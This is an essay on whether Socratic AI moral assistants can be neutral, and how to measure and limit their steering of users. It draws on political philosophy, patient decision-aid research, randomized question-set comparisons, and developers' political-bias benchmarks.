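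In 1989, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished neutrality of justification from neutrality in consequences. A state's actions are neutral in the first sense if it can defend them without assuming that one way of life is better than another. A designer who made an assistant ask everyone about happiness because she thought nothing else mattered would not be neutral in this sense, even if she had no idea which decisions the questions would lead to.

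An assistant is neutral in effect if it helps or hinders every side equally. Raz, who criticised the ideal of a neutral state, understood neutrality roughly this way. Rawls thought no state could achieve it, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others.

Suppose a quarry company makes an offer to 200 families who have graves on their land. Half want to sell and half refuse. They all use the same assistant, whose designer has no opinion about quarries. The assistant asks each family what reason they could give that an outsider would accept. The designer chose this question because families often have to explain such decisions to other people. Those who want to sell can easily say the money would clear a debt. Many of the others can say only that their people are buried there. If 10 of the sellers and 40 of the refusers change their minds, the split goes from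 100–100 to 130–70 in favour of selling. The assistant is neutral in aim and arguably neutral in justification, but not in effect.

An uneven effect isn't always unfair. Perhaps 30 of the 40 had refused only because they thought the law forbade moving the remains, and the assistant's question led them to check. To keep the numbers even, the assistant would have had to leave that mistake uncorrected.

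### Lara's argument from procedure

Lara thinks people are autonomous only if they identify with their values after giving them some rational consideration. If a designer's values heavily direct the conversation, the values a user ends up with are not distinctly her own. SocrAI must therefore not take sides on substantive values, which concern what is good or right. It may still enforce procedural values such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for facts, because these concern only how to reason.

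He then considers the objection that an assistant with no substantive values could only make people better at arguing, whatever they argued for. He replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail the procedural tests. Several incompatible positions would pass, and SocrAI should show the user as many of these as possible and let her choose.

The idea that better procedure can improve moral judgement comes partly from *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2016). They wanted to make people such as jurors, officials and members of ethics committees more likely to judge correctly, without first deciding which judgements are correct. To grade jurors by their verdicts, we would already have to know the right verdicts, and then show that our own judgement was reliable. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer uses "indirect" for methods that don't require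 deciding in advance which judgements are correct.

Schaefer and Savulescu took their solution from a 1951 article in which Rawls identified "competent judges" by their characteristics, not their opinions. They say a reliable judge reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the relevant facts, is open to changing her mind, can imagine what others are going through, and avoids bias.

### Where the argument takes sides

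The weakest point in this list is bias. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as letting irrelevant factors affect a moral judgement, and they admit that someone has to decide which factors are relevant. Their example is putting fellow citizens first, which some call bias and others fair priority. They defend their definition by saying that it rules out certain considerations without dictating a verdict. But ruling out a consideration can be enough to settle a case. If kinship doesn't count, a man who can pay for either his sister's operation or three strangers' operations has little reason to choose his sister.

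Another, more neutral definition counts people as biased only if they rely on factors they themselves consider irrelevant. That still includes someone who believes in equal treatment but marks down job applicants with foreign names. But it excludes a convinced racist, who thinks race is relevant, so the definition becomes more neutral only by leaving out more prejudice.

Lara's treatment of empathy has a similar problem. Like Schaefer and Savulescu, he tries to stay neutral by leaving out compassion. But a user needs to know how others feel only if their feelings bear on what she should do. Lara accepts that they do when he says moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal perspective that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests.

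Lara calls this perspective neutral, but being impartial between people is different from being neutral between moral views. Many people believe they owe their parents more than they owe strangers. Lara could accommodate them by saying that everyone has the same special duty to their own parents. He would find it harder to accommodate someone who believes that God's commands come before anyone's interests.

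Lara also says that SocrAI, unlike Socrates, doesn't hold that people should aim at one objective and universal truth. He expects this to reassure users who fear being led to a doctrine. Yet many Catholics and many utilitarians believe there is one true morality, so SocrAI disagrees with them on this point before the conversation starts. Lara could drop the claim without much loss, since an assistant can show people several positions without saying whether more than one could be right.

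Lara's reply about widely accepted positions creates a different difficulty. If the procedure rules out many of these positions, the people who hold them will have to change their views more than everyone else. The more the procedure improves people's views, the more uneven its effect is likely to be. Lara can accept this if he means only that SocrAI is neutral in aim and justification, but then he can't cite its neutrality as evidence that it doesn't change the distribution of opinions.

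The change of setting also matters, because Schaefer and Savulescu designed their list largely for people who judge on behalf of others. Most people would agree that a juror shouldn't favour her relatives, but a daughter choosing a care home for her father is supposed to favour him. An assistant that treated this as a bias would be applying a juror's standard to a family decision.

### People who reason in other ways

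Some people think good moral judgement doesn't depend on giving reasons. A hospice nurse might see that a patient is afraid to go home, although he insists that he wants to. After twenty years on the ward she is usually right, but she can't list the signs. If an assistant kept asking for her reasons, she might offer poor ones, notice that they were poor and begin to doubt a sound judgement.

Others rely on tradition, and the demand for reasons may disadvantage some traditions more than others. In Haidt's study of the brother and sister, many people couldn't explain why they objected. Volkman and Gabriels attribute this to Western cultures that don't teach people to express reasons based on sanctity, loyalty or authority. If they are right, asking for explicit reasons will unsettle people who hold a burial ground sacred more than people who want to clear a debt, even if the assistant asks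 both. This is only an explanation of one set of results, but it shows how a procedure could favour some conclusions without anyone intending it.

Volkman and Gabriels also question the value of consistency. They point out that killing in self-defence breaks the rule against killing but differs from killing for gain. Lara could answer that a rule with an exception is still consistent. Their other example is Rosa Parks, who broke the law in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and broke it again by refusing to pay the fine. But she acted consistently with her own principles, so the example doesn't count against asking people to be consistent with themselves.

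Religious believers may object to the demand for openness. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that even dogmatic religions value openness, because they depend on it to win converts, and that their followers reject criticisms after judging them unsuccessful. This fairly describes many theologians, but not someone who thinks that faith comes before argument and that being ready to give it up is itself a failing.

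A procedure that is neutral about people's starting points leaves bad ones in place. Discussing Huck Finn's choice about whether to turn Jim in, Schaefer and Savulescu reply that better logic, better facts and more empathy would all help Huck. They add that resolving a contradiction is an improvement in one respect, even if people are as likely to resolve it in the wrong direction as in the right one, because their original beliefs couldn't all be true.

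The second reply proves less than it seems to. Suppose Huck believes both that he must return Jim and that he mustn't. One of these beliefs is true. If he drops one at random, he is equally likely to keep the true belief or the false one, so on average half of what he believes about returning Jim is still true. His choice wouldn't be random either, since every adult he knows is on the side of slavery. Pressure from everyone around them is an obvious reason why people would systematically choose wrongly, though Schaefer and Savulescu say it is hard to see why they would.

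### Replies on behalf of the procedure

Lara's critics use many of the standards they question. Volkman and Gabriels would judge their AI mentors partly by whether users argue more clearly and cogently, and they think that anyone who calls an action wrong must be able to explain why. Schaefer and Savulescu note that Raz rejected reflective equilibrium but still accepted that logic and avoiding bias are important. A woman who complains that an assistant is harder on her tradition than on other people's is asking for consistency. This shows that the standards are much less controversial than a view about abortion or burial, though it doesn't make them neutral.

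Users can also consent to a procedure. Someone who opens an app that promises to test her arguments has agreed to the testing, just as someone who books a week in a monastery has agreed to follow its timetable. This consent is a good answer to the charge that the assistant imposes its standards, but it doesn't make the assistant neutral, just as the guest's consent doesn't make the monastery neutral about religion. The strength of the answer also depends on what the user knew. The families who refused to sell their land might not have agreed to the question about outsiders if they had known that it changed four times as many minds on their side as on the other.

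A defender might add that every conversation has some effect, and that some of the families would also have changed their minds after talking to a neighbour or a priest, or to nobody. Influence alone is therefore no objection to the assistant. But neighbours have different opinions, so their influences partly cancel out, whereas a single assistant could ask a million people the same question. If it moved two more people in every hundred one way than the other, the net shift would be 20,000 people.

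### Nudges towards reflection

An assistant might also deliberately influence users to get them to think. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely, without forbidding the others or much changing what they cost. For example, a cafeteria can nudge customers towards fruit by putting it at eye level. Lara and Rodríguez-López (2024) asked whether SocrAI could use nudges without manipulating people. Landes and colleagues think that these "Socratic nudges" could help people exercise their moral skills. They favour a Socratic design but deny that the design of such advisors is neutral.

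Lara and Rodríguez-López associate manipulation with influence that serves criteria other than the person's own, is hidden from her, and weakens her ability to resist. An acceptable nudge must therefore serve the user's own ends, be open enough that an attentive user can notice its purpose without understanding the software, and be easy to ignore. For example, if an assistant shows a red light because she has slept badly, she can see that the light is a suggestion to wait, and she can decide anyway.

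In their view, it is also acceptable for the assistant to remind a user that she said something different last week. The reminder relies on people's wish to appear consistent, but it prompts her to think, and she can easily see why the assistant mentioned it. They reject a subtler method, in which the assistant words its questions to make users less sure of themselves. SocrAI is meant to encourage doubt, but users would notice the wording only after it had influenced them, if at all. They also reject virtual reality that arouses strong compassion, because people would find it too hard to resist.

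These tests are useful, and rejecting slanted wording is stricter than one might expect from defenders of nudging. But Lara and Rodríguez-López assume that SocrAI's nudges meet the condition about foreign criteria because SocrAI is neutral, and its neutrality is the point in dispute. One bias they say nudges could correct is giving decisive weight to what the majority believes and values. Someone who trusts her community's customs may think this wise, and for her the nudge would serve a foreign criterion. They also recognise that some people feel a much stronger need than others to appear consistent, so the same motivating reminder could be easy for one user to ignore and hard for another.

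### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues agree with the critics that full neutrality is impossible, at least in politics. Neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance. The centre of the political spectrum is also a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can be certain of a designer's intentions or foresee all the effects of a system. Because language models generate words partly at random, a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular conversation.

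"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" argues that a model can't be fully neutral, but it follows Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree and describes eight ways of getting closer to it. A model might decline to answer, for example, or present every reasonable view, or state its own bias. Each method has drawbacks. Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and a model that declines to answer only one side's questions becomes more biased overall.

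Two of the eight conflict in a way that matters for a questioning assistant. Let *M*(*x* | *K*) be the system's reply to a message *x* from a user with characteristics *K*. Under uniform neutrality, another user with characteristics *L* gets much the same reply:

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

Under reflective neutrality, the system instead mirrors each user's outlook. Fisher and colleagues compare this to a therapist who stays neutral by repeating what the patient has said. An assistant that asked every family with a grave on its land the same questions would be uniform, but it would unsettle the refusers more. One that explored each family's own way of thinking would probably leave most families' views unchanged, including those of families who were wrong about the law. Moving towards one kind of neutrality can mean moving away from the other, so a designer who knows that neutrality comes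 in degrees still has to decide which kind to pursue.

Fisher and colleagues also tested several models that are now generations old. When asked for opinions on political issues, GPT-4o presented a range of reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers. That is a good score for single answers, but it doesn't measure how much a model steers the user over a whole conversation.

### Declaring a standpoint

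Volkman and Gabriels would seek neutrality in a whole collection of AI mentors rather than in each one. They compare the mentors to scientists, who each favour their own hypotheses while the rest of the community exposes their biases. A user who knows that a mentor is a Stoic can allow for that, but she might take the same questions for plain good sense if they came from a questioner with no declared outlook.

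If an assistant's questions reflect a standpoint, declaring it is more honest than claiming to have none. But declaring it may not protect the user from its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias.

SocrAI could also declare a standpoint by telling users at the start that it favors consistency and explicit reasons, that it takes no side on what they should conclude, and that this way of talking may not suit convictions they have learned from practice or faith. Lara would have to give up the claim to complete neutrality but could keep almost all of his design. He would then disagree with Volkman and Gabriels only about whether people learn more from a questioner with convictions or one without, and a trial could help settle that.

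### Three standards

Whether the assistant treated the 200 families fairly depends on the standard of fairness, so no trial could settle it. Someone who wants the assistant to have an even effect would call the difference between the 10 and the 40 unfair, unless mistakes on one side explain it. This standard matters most when many people's answers add up to a public decision, as in an election. But it can penalise an assistant for correcting errors that are more common on one side.

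One test of a fair procedure is whether every family got the same question and the designer had a good reason to choose it. The assistant probably passes this test. But those who refused can reply that a reason acceptable to outsiders was the wrong thing to ask for. Appealing to the procedure doesn't address their objection, because they object to the procedure itself.

A third standard is whether users would endorse the process if they were fully informed. They would need to know how the question affected other families and what else the assistant could have asked. This standard seems to suit private decisions best, because it leaves the judgement to the person who has to live with the result. It is also the hardest to apply, since someone has to decide what counts as full information, and the way the user hears it may influence her again. Users may also disagree, in which case the same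 question would be fair to one and unfair to another by this standard. One woman who sold her land might say the question helped her realise she had never had a reason to keep it, while another might say it made her ashamed of a reason she couldn't explain to strangers.

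## Ways to limit steering and to test for it

Whichever standard of fairness designers choose, they have to find out how much their assistant's questions influence people and how to reduce that influence. The best-tested precedent is the patient decision aid, a leaflet, video or website for people whose best choice of treatment or test depends on what matters to them. For example, a man with early prostate cancer may have several reasonable options, each with different risks.

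### Patient decision aids

An international collaboration founded in 2003 sets standards for patient decision aids. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* describes the collaboration's original 74-item checklist and explains that an aid doesn't advise people to choose one option over another. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) lists the 11 core subjects of an evidence update, including balanced information, ways of clarifying values and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

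In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) reviewed 40 articles and found that only 12 defined balance. They concluded that a balanced aid presents the options completely and without bias, in both content and format, so that people can process the information without bias. All ten studies that had measured balance with at least ten people did so by asking users whether the aid seemed balanced. The share who thought it completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. Aids that set out the options side by side got the highest ratings, but Abhyankar and colleagues caution that this shows only how balanced an aid seems. A side-by-side layout can look fair even when one column contains much better evidence than the other.

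Many decision aids include an exercise to help people work out what matters to them, such as listing pros and cons or spending a budget of points on the features of a treatment. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 of these values clarification methods. In the 11 trials that measured this, the exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). In 14 trials, they also reduced decisional conflict (feeling uncertain, uninformed or unsupported about a choice) by 0.20 standard deviations. These gains are modest and come largely from fairly similar groups of people making hypothetical decisions.

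The exercises that did most to align choices with values worked more like an advisor than a Socratic assistant. In multicriteria decision analysis, the user rates how much each outcome matters and a model calculates which option fits the ratings best. Witteman and colleagues point out that this method may have succeeded because the software shows people which option fits their ratings, and researchers then measure success by counting how many chose an option that fits. Open discussion, the method closest to a Socratic conversation, did not produce strong results. In one trial with people who had advanced cancer, it improved communication about their care but also increased their distress.

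Checking whether people's choices match their stated values also can't reveal steering, because the exercise may have shaped those values. If an exercise leads a man to care more about living longer and he then chooses the treatment most likely to extend his life, he passes the check. He would also pass if a different exercise had led him to care more about side effects and he had chosen accordingly.

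The choice of exercise can affect what people say they value without changing what they plan to do. One trial gave more than 900 men a balance sheet, a rating and ranking task, or a series of choices between imaginary options to help them think about prostate cancer screening. According to a summary by Witteman and colleagues, men who did the ranking task were more likely than those given the balance sheet to treat the risk of dying as the most important consideration, while men given the series of choices were slightly less likely to. Neither method changed how many men intended to be screened.

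### What each safeguard fixes and leaves

A designer can vary the order of the questions at random, or counterbalance them by using each order equally often. Either method stops an assistant from giving a million people the same first question, but the order each person gets still influences their answers, as it did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiment. An assistant could repeat its first question at the end and point out any change in the answer, though some people will repeat their first answer just to be consistent.

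The assistant can match its questions, so that each question about one option has a counterpart about the other. If it asks the daughter what could go wrong if her father stays at home, it also asks what could go wrong if he moves. Otherwise, each question could be fair on its own while most were about the dangers of staying. Even specialists can fail to balance the information they present. *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening*, a review of research on how people choose between bowel cancer tests, found that the choices researchers offered covered benefits and harms unevenly, and that almost half left such information out.

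Asking the same number of questions about each side hides the fact that one side may have more good reasons for it. It also doesn't make the questions equally forceful, because a fall on the stairs is easier to picture than a slow loss of interest in life. And a pair of questions assumes a choice between two options, so the daughter might never consider hiring a night nurse.

Showing the questions not asked would help with such omissions, which are common even in approved decision aids. *Patient decision aids* (Gheondea-Eladi, 2019) analysed 20 of these aids and found that 12 left some branches of the decision undiscussed. It also found several different options grouped together as not having the treatment. An assistant could list the questions it had considered but not asked, such as whether her father would accept a nurse, and let the daughter go back to any of them. But the same language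 model writes the list, so the list will also omit any subject the model never considered. If the list comes at the end, the daughter may already have made up her mind and treat it as a formality.

Users can also choose what the assistant asks about next. When the daughter says that she is worn out and that her father loves his garden, the assistant can ask which she would rather talk about. This gives the assistant less control over the follow-up questions, but she might keep choosing her tiredness and never reach the promise she made him. The assistant could name a subject she has avoided, which would be useful, but it would then be choosing the topic again.

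Disclosing an assistant's instructions would expose secret orders to change people's moral judgements, like those given to the chatbot Teng and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) links to the general instructions the company gives its chatbot. Disclosure should also cover who pays for the assistant, since a chain of care homes might offer one free to families. But published instructions don't reveal the habits a model acquired in training, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always follow its instructions. Users who know about a slant may still be influenced by it, as the experiment with warning labels on sycophantic chatbots found. Comparing several questioners from different traditions, as Volkman and Gabriels propose, might help users allow for the slant.

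A delay before a decision gives tiredness, anger or relief time to pass. It does less to undo steering, because most of the shift that Lyu and colleagues' chatbots produced remained two weeks later. But during a two-week delay, the daughter's father may fall again at home, and another family may take the vacant room. A delay makes most sense for a step that is hard to reverse and can safely wait, such as selling his house.

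A designer can later ask the daughter whether she still endorses the decision and the way she reached it. The timing matters because Witteman and colleagues include a trial in which an exercise reduced regret, but only after a year. They recommend measuring regret with a scale that includes a question about whether people would make the same choice again. The scale covers the decision but not the process, so a designer would need separate questions about how the assistant had treated her. If she does object, her father may already have moved, and her answer will help later users more than it helps her.

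### Comparing two sets of questions

Even with all these safeguards, a designer may not know how much steering remains. To measure it, researchers can randomly assign similar users to one of two reasonable-looking sets of questions and compare how far each group's opinions shift.

Suppose testers want to check an assistant that helps people decide on care for a parent. Question set A starts with the parent's last fall, how the nights go and the carer's own health, and covers the parent's wishes later. Set B starts with what the parent has said and what the parent would lose by moving, and covers safety later. Two people with different leanings should write the sets, and outside reviewers should agree that either set would be acceptable on its own.

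Each participant first rates their leaning from 1 (certain that the parent should stay at home) to 7 (certain that he should move). The researchers then randomly assign each participant to one of the two sets, so that the groups should differ only by chance before the questions begin. Both groups use the same language model for the same length of time, with the same rule for stopping. Everyone then rates their leaning again. *Decision making biases in the allied health professions* describes a similar method in research on clinicians, in which two groups see versions of a case that differ in only one respect, such as the order of the information.

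Say that group A moves from an average of 5.0 to 5.6, and group B from 5.0 to 4.7. The effect of the choice of set is the difference between the two shifts:

(5.6 − 5.0) − (4.7 − 5.0) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

The choice of set therefore changed the average by 0.9 points. The result doesn't show which set caused the difference, because neither is a neutral baseline. A third group that spent the same time thinking alone could serve as one. If its average also rose to 5.6, set B would be the one that had shifted the average.

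The groups need to be large enough to rule out chance. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 people in each group would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.3 points. With 20 in each group, it would be about zero to 1.8. An effect of only 0.2 points could still matter in a widely used assistant, but the researchers would need nearly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

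A company might prefer to report the average drift across all its users, which is easier to measure but can hide the steering. In the example, with equal groups, the average is (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.15, which is easy to dismiss. If the groups had instead moved by +0.45 and −0.45, the average would be zero, but the choice of set would still make a difference of 0.9 points.

Opposite shifts among users can also cancel out in the average. If half the users go from 5 to 6 and the other half from 5 to 4, the average stays at 5 even though everyone moved. Something similar happened in a 2003 trial of an exercise about prostate cancer screening, which Witteman and colleagues include in their review. Screening fell overall and among white men but rose among African American men. Researchers should look at subgroups and the spread of opinions as well as the average.

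Zero drift may even be a sign of influence. Suppose people who think alone move from 5.0 to 5.5 because many of them remember a danger they had overlooked. An assistant whose users stay at 5.0 may have distracted them from that danger.

Comparing two sets of questions can miss a slant they share. If both leave out the cost of care, for example, they may produce identical shifts. Fixed lists also can't test how the model follows up or when it stops, because both depend on what the user says. To test those, researchers could randomly assign the model one of two sets of instructions and let it write the questions. Because participants are deciding about their real parents, researchers should show everyone the other set of questions before they act on their decision.

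### Tests of the models

Developers more often test models without any users. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMAeval, a benchmark for testing how well language models could serve as moral assistants. It covers two kinds of reasoning. In what the paper calls abductive reasoning, the model starts from a value such as loyalty and works out what that value would require in a particular situation. In deductive reasoning, the model checks whether an action and its consequences meet that requirement. In the daughter's case, the model might first turn loyalty into a rule against moving her father without asking him, then find that signing a contract in secret breaks that rule.

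Models judge reasoning they are given in half of the benchmark and write their own in the other half, which another language model grades. The best of the 18 models tested, Qwen 2.5-32B, had a composite score of 62.19, which averages the two halves and subtracts a penalty for misjudging how convincing the reasoning is. Models were generally worse at abductive reasoning. The scores for written reasoning are uncertain because the grader matched human ratings on only 75% of test examples.

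Galatolo and colleagues tested only openly available models and left out those that reason at length before answering, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use now. The benchmark also has no user for the model to question, and its values come from a fixed list. A model could get full marks and still lead every user towards the same conclusion.

Anthropic and OpenAI test for something closer to steering, though only in politics. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering one topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic ran the Claude models with its instructions about political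 balance and GPT-5 without any, which may explain part of the gap between them.

GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of the pairs in a smaller sample, which reduces the concern about using a Claude model to grade. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. But agreement between models doesn't guarantee that they are right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

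A model can do well on this test by arguing equally hard for whichever side the user requests. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers. Arguing this way may be fair to people who want help with an essay, but an assistant that helped all its users defend their existing opinions would not help them examine those opinions. Some of the traits Anthropic has trained into its models may discourage such examination. Under one of them, Claude's role in discussing topics that might involve biases is to "inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". The designer of a Socratic assistant built on such a model might have to overcome this training.

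OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded every answer for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. All the models showed more bias on charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias, partly because few conversations are politically slanted.

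Both companies have since released newer models, so the methods matter more now than the scores. Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers only one response to one short prompt at a time, and OpenAI also scores individual responses, so neither test suits an assistant that asks a series of questions. Such an assistant might ask the daughter what happened when her father last fell, how she has been sleeping, who would come if he called out at night, and what he enjoys about his house. A grader who saw any one of these questions would probably pass it, but three of the four bring up reasons for the move. OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage wouldn't help much, because a single question usually concerns only one side. Depending on how strict the grader was, nearly every question would be marked down or all of them would pass.

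Developers could extend Anthropic's pairs to whole conversations. Two simulated daughters would give the assistant the same facts, one leaning towards the care home and the other against it. After 20 exchanges, a grader would read both transcripts and count the questions that raised reasons for each option. The grader would also record which remarks the assistant followed up, whether it paraphrased them accurately, and what each daughter said just before the assistant ended the conversation. This test would be cheap enough to repeat for every new version of the assistant. But simulated daughters have no real decision to make, so developers would still have to test the questions on people to learn how much they shift views.
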